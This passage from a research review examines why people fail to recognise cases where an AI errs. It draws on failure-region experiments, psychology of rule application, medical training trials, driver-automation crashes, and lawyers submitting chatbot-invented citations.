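Bansal and colleagues studied precise failure regions, using a game in which every feature was easy to see. Participants labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing "compute" earned nothing.

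The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to spot a defect. Participants could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) explains that participants knew the payoffs and that Marvin was right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

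Participants could learn the error boundary only from the feedback after each object, so the experiments did not separate discovering a failure region from recognising the cases in it. People who had been told the boundary beforehand might have done much better.

In one game, Marvin was wrong on all small circles and right on everything else. One participant lost money on a small red circle and soon began to override Marvin on small red circles. They kept accepting its advice on small blue circles until they learned to override those too, and then made a mistake on another small red one. The participant made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 of 100 rounds, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Their early rule was too narrow, which led to misses. A broader rule, such as "all small shapes", would have led to false alarms.

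### Simple and complicated boundaries

Bansal and colleagues made the boundary more complicated by adding alternatives. Instead of failing only on objects that were red and square, Marvin might fail on objects that were either red and square or small and circular. Participants earned less when there were two alternatives. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features (from two to seven), because there were more possible rules to consider.

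Participants sometimes did better with a longer rule. For a given number of visible features, they earned more when the rule combined more of them with "and". The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If objects differ in size, colour and shape, with two options for each, "small circle" covers two kinds of object and "small red circle" covers only one. Someone can learn to distrust a single kind of object without working out a general rule.

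The researchers show these differences in graphs and don't report whether chance could explain them. Each condition began with 25 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless answers. This exclusion left about 19 people per condition and probably also removed some who had tried but failed to learn the boundary.

People who understood the boundary earned more. Bansal describes asking participants when they thought Marvin was wrong and grading their answers without looking at their scores. Those with a correct answer earned the most, followed by those with a partly correct one, and then those who were wrong or unsure.

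### Boundaries with some randomness

In the experiments on simplicity, Marvin was always wrong inside the region and always right outside it. Bansal and colleagues then made its errors less predictable. The table shows the four versions, with the average payoff from accepting Marvin's advice inside and outside the region.

| Errors inside the region | Errors outside the region | Payoff from accepting inside | Payoff from accepting outside | Share of people making the right choice |
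|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% |

Errors outside the region hurt participants' performance the most. When Marvin was occasionally wrong on objects that the true rule didn't cover, participants barely improved over 100 objects. An isolated error on a large blue square could easily make someone doubt a correct rule about small circles.

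The payoffs may explain part of this result. In the last version, accepting Marvin's advice outside the region earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Participants had less reason to learn the boundary, and a cautious person who always pressed "compute" gave up little.

Randomness inside the region also had an effect. In the version where Marvin was wrong 70% of the time there, fewer than half of participants trusted it in some of the rounds where it was right. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that people struggled to trust Marvin and learn the boundary. But if those objects were inside the region, even someone who knew the rule perfectly would have overridden Marvin by pressing "compute", because accepting its answer lost 10 cents on average.

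Errors that follow a strict rule can also look random if the rule depends on features people can't see, as Bansal and colleagues point out.

### A boundary that moves

Bansal also describes games in which the boundary changed. Participants saw 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some participants, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These participants earned more than the researchers expected them to earn without an update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. They earned less than expected without an update, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

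The difference makes sense given the payoffs. Someone who still distrusted large blue squares gave up 4 cents each time, while someone who trusted Marvin when it made a new kind of error lost 16 cents. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used earlier games to estimate what people would have scored without an update.

Few researchers have followed up on this work on the shape of error boundaries. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how easily people can learn the pattern.

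### When the AI is usually right inside the region

Coverage and error ratio, the two measures from Stringham and colleagues, show how mixed a failure region can be. Suppose an AI answers 300 questions and gets 50 wrong. Sixty of the questions involve converting units, and the AI gets 20 of those wrong and 40 right.

- coverage = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%
- error ratio = 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5

The AI is wrong on a third of the unit conversions and on an eighth of the other questions (30 of 240), so the warning is worth giving. But a user who checks the unit conversions will find two correct answers for every wrong one.

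A narrower description can raise the region's error ratio but reduce its coverage. Suppose 15 of the 60 questions require two conversions, and the AI gets 12 of these wrong. A warning about double conversions has an error ratio of 4 (12 ÷ 3), but its coverage is only 24% (12 ÷ 50). The AI's other 8 conversion errors now lie outside the region.

Even in the least reliable region of the Marvin experiments, the AI was much more consistent than it would be in a region with an error ratio of 0.5. The table shows, for several regions, how often a user would see the AI get the first three cases right if its errors were independent.

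| Region | Error ratio | AI accuracy inside the region | Chance that the first three cases are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin, 85% errors | 5.7 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Marvin, 70% errors | 2.3 | 30% | 3% |
| Road images with one to four traffic lights | 0.61 | 62% | 24% |
| Lowest ratio that Stringham and colleagues treated as worth teaching | 0.5 | 67% | 30% |
| A ratio that might still deserve a warning in medicine | 0.33 | 75% | 42% |

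At a ratio of 0.5, three users in ten would see the AI succeed on their first three cases in the region. They might decide that the warning was wrong, or they might keep believing it but narrow its meaning. For example, they might assume that "unit conversions" means only difficult ones, and then miss the next ordinary conversion that the AI gets wrong.

These reactions are plausible, but neither set of experiments tested them. Marvin's users had experience but no warning. The participants taught by Stringham and colleagues had descriptions, but they judged the questions without seeing whether the AI got them right.

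The warning can be useful even when the AI is usually right inside the region. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting advice that is right two-thirds of the time would lose about 2.7 cents per object on average, so a user should override it every time. If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps only if the user is more accurate than the AI on these cases. A user who overrides a correct answer inside the region has still placed the case correctly, though it may feel like a false alarm.

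Users will also see errors outside the regions they have learned about. In the school mathematics problems that Stringham and colleagues analysed, only one group had a high enough error ratio for GPT-4o, and it contained 11.2% of the model's errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups did, and together they contained 37.6%. A user who knew these groups perfectly would still see most of the AI's errors elsewhere, as in the version of the Marvin game where people barely improved.

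Failure regions are likely to become more mixed as AI systems improve. Stringham and colleagues note that finding the rare failures of a very accurate model may require a lower error ratio. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases overall and 10% of cases in one region, the region's error ratio is only 0.11. About 59% of users would see the AI get their first five cases in that region right.

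## Why does a rule people can state fail them on a concrete case?

Even when a failure region is clearly defined and its features are easy to see, a user who knows the description may not apply it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that a physician, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, yet still make mistakes when applying them. He suggested that the person may lack a natural talent for judgement or may have had too little practice with examples and real cases.

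Kant uses "judgement" to mean "the capacity to subsume under rules", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*. This is the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Recognising that a case belongs to a failure region is a judgement of this kind.

Kant argued that no rule can replace judgement, because people would need judgement to apply that rule too. Suppose a user knows that an AI often fails on questions about public relations, but isn't sure which questions count. The user could add a second rule that a question counts if it is about how an organisation communicates with the public. If the next question is about a company's letter to its shareholders, the user has to judge whether shareholders are "the public". A third rule about shareholders would have doubtful cases too.

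This regress shows that applying a rule always takes some judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement is hard or that people often get it wrong. An extra rule can replace a difficult judgement with an easy one. Johnson and colleagues did this in the guide for their giraffe photographs, since almost anyone can see whether there is food in a hand or a mouth.

Psychologists have studied two ways people can fail to apply a rule they can state. A person may not think of the rule when they see the case, or may have it in mind but still judge the case by its resemblance to earlier ones. The experiments used puzzles, drawings and medical cases, not AI, so extending the results to AI users is an inference.

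### Cases that don't bring the rule to mind

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weak ray would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

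Some students had already read a story with the same solution. In it, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads leading there. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so they all reach the fortress at the same time.

In one experiment, students memorised this story and two unrelated ones for what seemed to be a recall test. After a short break, they worked on the tumour puzzle. The instructions for 12 students added that one of the stories might give them a hint, without saying which, and 11 of them (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 students who didn't get that instruction, only 3 (20%) found it. Two of those three had only part of the solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted.

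Both groups had recalled the general's story about equally well, averaging 32 to 34 of its 43 points, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Of the 15 students without the hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories.

Seeing the puzzle first didn't help. In another experiment, 20 students spent ten minutes on the tumour puzzle, memorised the general's story and then returned to the puzzle. 35% then found the solution without a hint, and another 30% found it after one. Among 17 students who read the story first, the figures were 41% and 35%. Of the 28 students in these two groups who eventually found the solution, 12 needed the hint.

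Pedone (2001) gives rounded figures for these experiments and for a second series that Gick and Holyoak published in 1983. About 10% of people found the solution without reading a story, and about 30% found it after reading one. Roughly another 50% found it when given a hint to use the story.

If warnings about an AI work the same way, experiments may underestimate how often people miss a case. Stringham and colleagues asked the participants they taught to say, for each question, whether they would use the AI. Being asked is a reminder, much like the hint, and someone who opens an AI system to get an answer doesn't get one.

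This problem may be smaller with AI. A fortress and a tumour have little in common on the surface, and Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people connect problems far less often when they come from different fields and look different. A warning about unit conversions and a question that asks for kilometres in miles are much more alike. The students also had reason to think that the memory test and the puzzle were unrelated, while a user knows that the warning is about the AI on the screen. People also sometimes make the connection by themselves, as Christensen and Schunn (2005) found when people who received no hint still used clues to puzzles they had tried earlier and not solved.

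### Remembering a warning at the right moment

Bauernschmidt repeated the hint experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and got a similar result. The paper compares noticing an analogy to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as passing on a message when you next see a colleague. A user who has been told where an AI fails has a similar task, because they have to remember to doubt the AI whenever that kind of case comes up.

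Researchers on prospective memory distinguish between cues that people already attend to as part of their ongoing work and cues that they don't. People generally respond more reliably to the first kind. For example, a proofreader who has agreed to report every mention of a certain company will come across the name just by reading, but one who has agreed to report every page in a slightly different typeface could read every word without ever thinking about the typeface.

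The same difference could matter for a radiologist who knows that an AI scores Philips mammograms too low, as Blum and colleagues found in the Swiss screening programme. Even if the screen shows the machine's make in a corner, a radiologist who is studying the tissue could accept a low score without thinking of the warning, despite being able to state it. A warning about dense breast tissue should be easier to remember at the right moment, because radiologists look at density anyway. This is a prediction from research on memory, and no one observed it in the Swiss programme.

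A visible feature may still be a poor warning sign. The traffic-light card from Mozannar and colleagues was a better one, because participants were already looking for traffic lights when they had to notice how many there were.

### Teaching medical students to spot situations that lead to mistakes

Medical educators have tried to teach people to recognise situations where their own thinking is likely to go wrong. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported a controlled trial of such teaching with final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine placement.

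During the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases. One is stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, and so missing a second. The other is settling on a common diagnosis that comes easily to mind when the right one is uncommon. Students practised on cases with X-rays or electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and the instructors told them that both biases could occur in many other contexts. Another 46 students had the time for private study instead.

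More than three weeks later, all of them took an exam that included six test cases. Two had a second diagnosis, two looked as if they might have one but didn't, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that was easy to mistake for a common one.

| | With the seminar | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
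| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The students who had attended the seminar reported a second diagnosis in 64% of the cases that had only one diagnosis, and looked for a second in 52% of the cases that had two. Reporting a second diagnosis isn't quite the same as looking for one, but there is no sign that these students could tell which cases needed a longer search.

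The trial was not randomised. The first eight groups of students to arrive had the seminar and the next three did not. It was also too small to reliably detect an improvement of much less than 20 percentage points. The answers don't show whether the students who went wrong forgot the seminar, failed to see that a case was of the kind it described, or recognised the danger but lacked the medical knowledge to deal with it. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers' earlier study of 56 students, *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, found no benefit even in tests soon after the teaching. However, that study lacked an adequate control group.

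Sherbino and colleagues suggest that students may not make the snap judgements the seminar was meant to correct, because beginners tend to work through a case deliberately. The theory behind the seminar is also disputed. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues caution in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) that much of the evidence for such biases comes from psychology students answering questions that need no expertise.

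A warning about stopping too early is also hard to apply because a case with two diagnoses can look just like a case with one until someone finds the second. The warning "the AI misses small tumours" is hard to apply for the same reason. Most failure descriptions are more concrete than the warning about stopping too early, so the seminar's failure is weak evidence against them.

Teaching about particular illnesses may work better. *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, an editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, discusses a trial in which such teaching seemed to improve doctors' diagnoses of patients with diarrhoea or jaundice. The editorial points out that the benefit might not extend to chest pain or breathlessness, and that each condition requires separate teaching. The corresponding choice for AI users is between a general reminder that the AI makes mistakes and a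 description of each kind of case it gets wrong.

### Judging a case by what it resembles

People can also have a rule in mind and still misjudge a case because it looks like an earlier one. In the best-known demonstration, by Allen and Brooks (1991), participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals. An animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "Digger" otherwise.

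Participants practised on eight animals, then saw eight new ones, each identical to a practised animal except that it had gained or lost spots. An animal with six legs, a round body and spots has two of the three features, so it is a Builder. Without its spots it has only one, so it is a Digger, although it looks almost the same.

Participants were slower or less accurate when a new animal looked, overall, like one they had practised on from the other category, even though the rule was enough to classify every animal.

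Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found a flaw in this design. The misleading animals were harder to sort by the rule itself, so the extra errors might have had nothing to do with resemblance. Someone who checks legs, body and spots in that order can stop after two features if both point to the same category. Changing the spots changes an animal's category only if its legs and body point to different categories, so the misleading animals always required a third check, while many of the others didn't. The easiest animals to sort, those with all three features or none, were never misleading because changing one feature doesn't change their category.

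The researchers repeated the experiment with the features in a different order and compared only animals that required all three checks. They also tried two other kinds of lookalike. The table shows how often students put a new animal in the wrong category.

| How the new animal differed from the practised one | Errors if both were in the same category | Errors if they were in different categories |
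|---|---|---|
| Spots added or removed | 6% | 10% |
| Angular body made round, or the reverse | 3% | 45% |
| Spots exchanged for stripes, with the body parts scattered over the screen | 17% | 32% |

With the original drawings, the effect of resemblance was no longer statistically significant. The effect was very large when the new animal differed in body shape, which made it a closer lookalike. Ten other students, who saw the pictures for 0.3 seconds, chose the animals with a different body shape as the better match 76% of the time. The practised animals that later had misleading lookalikes had not been harder to sort than the rest, so the 45% can't be due to the animals themselves. Even when students sorted a misleading lookalike correctly, they typically took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others.

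Forgetting the rule can't be the cause either, because the students had it on a sheet of paper in front of them the whole time. But only 20 students took part in the version with the different body shapes, and they had instructions to be quick as well as accurate. Most people probably spend more than two seconds on an AI's answer. Thibaut and Gelaes also conclude that the resemblance misleads people only if two whole drawings match almost perfectly.

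More time may not remove the effect. Allen's doctoral thesis from the same line of research, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (1990), reports that misleading lookalikes still caused trouble when participants concentrated on accuracy and answered much more slowly. Fewer than half of these participants mentioned resemblance when asked why they had made mistakes. People usually noticed a mistake at once, though, which suggests they were still checking their answers against the rule. An AI user who realises a moment too late that a case was in the failure region could still correct the decision if the software has an undo button.

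The effect also disappeared when written lists of features replaced the drawings. Resemblance may therefore be a bigger problem for people checking an AI's work on images than for those checking its answers to written questions.

### How far resemblance misleads people under other rules

A rule that requires two features out of three may itself encourage people to judge by overall likeness, since they have to count matches. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, raised this objection and tested two other rules on geometric figures. Under the simple rule, a figure belonged to the category if it had an upside-down triangle at the side. Under the longer rule, it also needed a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. The test figures varied in how closely they resembled the practice figures in details that were irrelevant to both rules.

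People made errors on 2.8% of figures with the simple rule and 7.6% with the longer rule. Resemblance had no significant effect on errors with the simple rule. Among figures that satisfied the longer rule, people wrongly rejected about 4.6% of those that closely resembled a practice figure and 6.1% of those that didn't. This difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the gap between 3% and 45% for the imaginary animals.

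Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) ran further experiments of this kind and concluded in *Exemplar similarity and rule application* that people can't deliberately switch off the effect of resemblance, which mostly changed how fast they answered. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) reports that participants in these experiments made errors on only 5% to 9% of figures, whereas judging purely by resemblance would have produced errors on half. They accepted familiar-looking figures faster, even when they learned after each answer whether it was right. Allen reached a different conclusion about control, having found that people could resist resemblance when it was misleading for nearly every item.

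So a misleading resemblance seems to cause many errors only when the match is very close. AI users can meet such close matches. Suppose an AI often fails on pictures of highways at night with no cars. A user who knows this is checking its answers on pictures from a single dashboard camera, and has just accepted a dozen correct answers about a dark highway with a few cars on it. The next picture shows the same road without cars. The features the user knows to look for are all easy to see, but the picture looks almost exactly like the ones the AI got right, so someone working quickly might accept this answer too.

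The AI's successes inside a failure region could have a similar effect. A new case in that region may feel safe because it looks like one the AI got right. This is also an inference from the drawings.

Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, found that people gave more weight to a feature that looked as it had during learning than to a new-looking version that fitted the rule equally well, even when they knew the rule from the start. A user who learned from pictures taken in heavy rain that an AI fails on blurry photographs may therefore be slower to apply that warning to a picture blurred by motion.

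It is unclear whether experience makes people rely more on resemblance, though Allen suggests that it can. In *On what it means to automatize a rule*, Kovacs and Ashby (2022) analysed about 633,000 judgements and found that long practice made people's responses to similar-looking items automatic, but did not automate their use of the verbal rule. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) found no consistent shift from rules to remembered examples as people learned more, and some of their participants used both.

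### Sorting cases by their surface

Resemblance can mislead people even when they aren't comparing a case with a particular earlier one, if they classify cases by the wrong features. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked beginners and experts in physics to sort textbook problems. Beginners tended to group them by the objects they mentioned, such as springs or sloping surfaces, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy.

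A warning about where an AI fails can name a principle that people can define but don't reliably recognize in a problem. Suppose an AI often fails on problems about conservation of energy. A beginner who has seen one example with a spring may distrust the AI on every problem with a spring, including some that need a different principle, and trust it on a roller coaster problem that does need conservation of energy. The beginner could still recite the warning and define the principle correctly. A physicist would have much less difficulty, because physicists already sort problems by the principle needed to solve them.

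Participants in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues may have made the same kind of error when they seemed to mistake machine learning questions for mathematics and moral scenarios for sociology.

### Checking every case against a list

The main objection to applying this research to AI is that users don't have to remember a warning unprompted. An employer could require them to check every case against a short list, such as whether the question involves a unit conversion, whether the picture was taken at night, or whether the image came from a Philips machine. Each item would work like Gick and Holyoak's hint but be more specific, since Gick and Holyoak didn't tell people which story to use. If people miss cases mostly because nothing reminds them of the warning, a list could prevent many of those misses with little effort.

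A list should help less when a case misleads by resembling another. Students who saw the imaginary animals had the complete rule in front of them and still misclassified 45% of the closest misleading lookalikes. But they didn't have to check the rule each time, so a user who must record a separate answer to "Are there any cars?" may well do better than someone who only has the rule available. Users would also still have to judge each feature for themselves, as Kant's argument implies, and that is easy for cars on a road but hard for "complex problems".

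O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested something similar in medical diagnosis. They randomly assigned 76 people, from medical students to senior doctors, to diagnose simulated cases with a debiasing exercise or without it. The exercise didn't improve their accuracy, although those who used it believed it worked. It was meant to counter bias in general, so a list of the kinds of case on which a particular AI fails might do better. But the result is a reason to test such lists by the decisions people make, not by whether they find the lists helpful.

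Checking also takes time on every case, including the many outside any failure region. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a user would have had to answer five questions about each school mathematics problem. Each question also adds a chance of a false alarm, which matters most when failure regions are rare. Software could answer some of the questions instead. For example, it can read the make of an X-ray machine from the image file and show the warning only on the images it applies to, so the radiologist has nothing to remember or check.

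## Does the problem appear in driving, legal work and everyday chatbot use?

A driver supervising a partly automated car may have only three seconds to respond, while a radiologist can go through a checklist before accepting an AI's answer. Manufacturers also document these cars' limits, so researchers can tell drivers about a limit, take them beyond it and see what they do.

### Warned drivers on a test track

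Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, asked Volvo employees to supervise a car that steered itself and followed another car around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the lane. The test car did not brake or give a warning. The drivers had about three seconds to steer or brake, although they could have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

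All 76 drivers had been told about the car's limits. Sixteen had read a two-page manual, which also covered the driver's duty to intervene. The other 60 had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. The trainers explained that the car didn't detect objects on the road and went through a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around one, which was almost exactly what happened in the test.

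| Preparation | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Rubbish bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training | Rubbish bag | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Training | Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |

In total, 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Half of the trained drivers had instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, but this didn't help. Nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the other half.

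Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One of the trained drivers recalled thinking "no it might handle this". In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had learned that it wouldn't.

Some of these drivers probably did miss a case they had been warned about. One explained that the car had braked for the vehicle in front throughout the drive, and that the obstacle was also a direct one. That driver seems to have grouped the obstacle with something the car handled well rather than with the objects it couldn't detect. But just as many trained drivers hit the rubbish bag, which looks nothing like a moving car.

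Other drivers failed at a different step. One had read the manual but "did not know that I should act on my own", so they hadn't taken in the warning. Three of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised early on that they had to intervene. Others may have remembered the warning but stopped believing it after half an hour of smooth driving. The study didn't test what the drivers remembered just before the obstacle appeared, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

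Waiting to see what the AI does is also much more dangerous in a car. A doctor can look at an AI's answer before deciding whether to doubt it. Here, the car failed by doing nothing, and a driver who waited to be sure it wouldn't act had no time left to steer.

Distraction explains part of the result, although Victor and colleagues stress that the drivers who crashed looked at the obstacle. In the last five seconds, 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

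The study has other weaknesses. No group met the obstacle without a warning, so the study can't show how many crashes the warnings prevented. The drivers described their trust and expectations only after the event, when it may have been easier to say they had trusted the car than to admit they hadn't been listening. They also knew they were in an experiment, with staff in the back seat, and some said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

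Training had a more encouraging result in a small study by DeGuzman (2019), who taught 16 drivers to identify predictable kinds of automation failure. The drivers changed how they watched the road before these failures. They also put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. Trained drivers can therefore recognise at least some failures in time, but an average improvement doesn't show how often they still missed one.

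No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure both what drivers know about a system's limits and how they respond when it exceeds them. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded later to hazards when the car controlled its steering and speed than when they drove it themselves. Automation could cause this delay whether or not drivers know its limits.

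### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on Autopilot on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The Almanac, a local news outlet, reports that the car veered left towards the area between the main lanes and an exit for another highway, and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 mph. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have saved Huang's life, but *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* reports that it was already damaged and out of use.

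The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported that Huang had previously complained about the car steering towards the barrier at this spot. If so, he had discovered the failure region himself, and it was unusually easy to describe and see because it was a single place on a familiar road.

The NTSB also concluded that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him. This is a rival explanation, because he may have been looking at the phone and not noticed that he was at the place he had complained about. But distraction doesn't explain why he left the car to steer itself there. The evidence from the crash can't show whether he had forgotten about the problem, hadn't realised how close he was, or thought that the car would manage this time.

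The same difficulty arises in other crashes. The NTSB's overview, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, warns that drivers of partly automated cars can stop paying attention for long periods, and that monitoring their grip on the steering wheel does not adequately guard against this. Its page on *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which partly automated cars hit stopped vehicles. These resemble the test with the inflatable car, but the Philadelphia investigation also dealt with drunk driving, and a drunk driver may fail to react to a stopped vehicle regardless of what they know about the car.

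### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have much more time than drivers to catch an AI's mistakes, and by now most have probably heard that chatbots invent court cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. The decision cites a database that by then listed 239 US cases of lawyers submitting AI-invented material.

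In July 2025, a bankruptcy lawyer told a court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could produce fake cases. The judge imposed a $5,500 penalty and ordered him to attend a course on the dangers of AI, according to the decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. A court can reject ignorance as an excuse without establishing what the lawyer knew, and lawyers in this position have a reason to describe their state of mind in the way that seems least blameworthy.

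The clearest admission comes from *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Matthew Reeves, a partner at Butler Snow, used ChatGPT to find support for two routine legal points and added the citations it gave him to two motions without looking them up. Five citations in the motions were false, including one to a supposed 2021 decision called *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*. The only case of that name the judge could find was about a traffic offence in 1939.

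Reeves told the court that he "was aware of the limitation on use" of AI at his firm and had not complied with it. Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'* reports that the firm said it had warned all its lawyers since 2023 about using language models for research and had told them to verify every citation. The judge disqualified Reeves and two colleagues from the case, and Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she pointed to the firm's repeated warnings. Reeves admitted knowing the firm's rule, which doesn't necessarily mean he knew that chatbots invent citations, though he had very probably heard that.

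In another case, the lawyer almost certainly knew about the risk of fake citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which the opposing side found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations in the lawyer's brief and told the court. The lawyer then submitted more false citations in a new brief and in his response to the court's order about possible sanctions.

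### A warning that covers every citation

These lawyers may not have failed to recognise a case in the way a driver or radiologist might, because the warning that chatbots invent citations applies to every citation a chatbot produces. Anyone who knows that a citation came from a chatbot also knows that the warning applies, but the warning doesn't show which citations are false.

Suppose a chatbot supplies 20 citations for a brief and two of them are invented. The lawyer has no reason to suspect those two more than the other 18. Checking five at random would miss both fakes 55% of the time (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 ≈ 0.55), and might leave the lawyer more confident in the list. To be sure of catching both, the lawyer has to look up all 20.

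Failing to check is therefore a rival explanation for these cases. A lawyer might fully understand the risk and still skip the check because of a deadline or because the brief seems good enough. In a patent dispute between Lexos and Overstock, for example, the lawyer who wrote most of a brief admitted that he hadn't checked the AI's citations. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* reports that he said he had been caring for two dying relatives at the time. He needed more time or a colleague to do the checking, rather than a better description of where the AI fails.

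Recognizing individual errors matters more when the warning is too narrow. Elrod notes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that don't exist. The brief in *Fletcher* attributed several sentences to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain them. A lawyer who remembered that "chatbots invent cases" and conscientiously checked for invented cases could find *Fox v. Vice*, conclude that the citation was sound and miss the false quotations.

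A warning about AI also fails if the reader doesn't know a text came from an AI. William Cranford, the lawyer who filed the two Butler Snow motions, told the court he hadn't known Reeves had used ChatGPT. He had checked his supervisor's additions for grammar and typing errors, but didn't normally check citations his supervisors added. Even if Cranford knew that AI invents citations, he had no reason to connect that knowledge with these five, because nothing on the page showed that they came from ChatGPT.

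Something similar may have happened in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), a New York case about a collapsed house. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had copied from another lawyer's brief that she found in a legal database. Judge Linda Kevins thought it more likely that an AI had given her a convincing, well-written argument that she didn't take the time to verify. She should have checked the citations either way, but this would be a problem of hidden features only if her account is true, because then she couldn't see where the citations had come from.

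### Failures that chatbot users don't react to

Courts never see most chatbot conversations, so evidence about everyday use has to come from the conversations themselves. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They came from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

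Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, labelled each conversation in two stages. First, it and two other models tagged details such as a factual error by the AI or a sign of frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted to the failure.

| Outcome | Conversations | Share of failures |
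|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | – |
| Failure, user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Failure, user didn't react | 49,368 | 79% |
| User reacted to some problems and not others | 5,557 | 9% |

By this count, 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and in most of those the user gave no sign of noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels (a kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same summaries, but on 86% (a kappa of 0.62) when they read the conversations themselves. The labels are therefore less certain than the first figure suggests, and the two models could also agree on a label that is wrong.

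The 79% is also a poor measure of how many failures people overlook. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. Someone who sees that the answer is useless and closes the window has noticed the failure, but the record contains no reaction. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, 50% of failures had no recorded reaction.

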